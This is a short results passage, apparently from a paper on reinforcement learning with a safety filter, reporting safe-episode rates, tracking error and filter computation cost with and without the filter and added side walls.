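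Removing the filter after training reduced the share of safe episodes to 0%. A policy that trained without the filter and had it added afterwards was safe in 100% of episodes, but its tracking was 41% to 45% worse than that of a policy trained with the filter. Adding two side walls raised the number of inequalities in the filter's program from 110 to 312 and the time per decision from 0.6 to 0.8 milliseconds.
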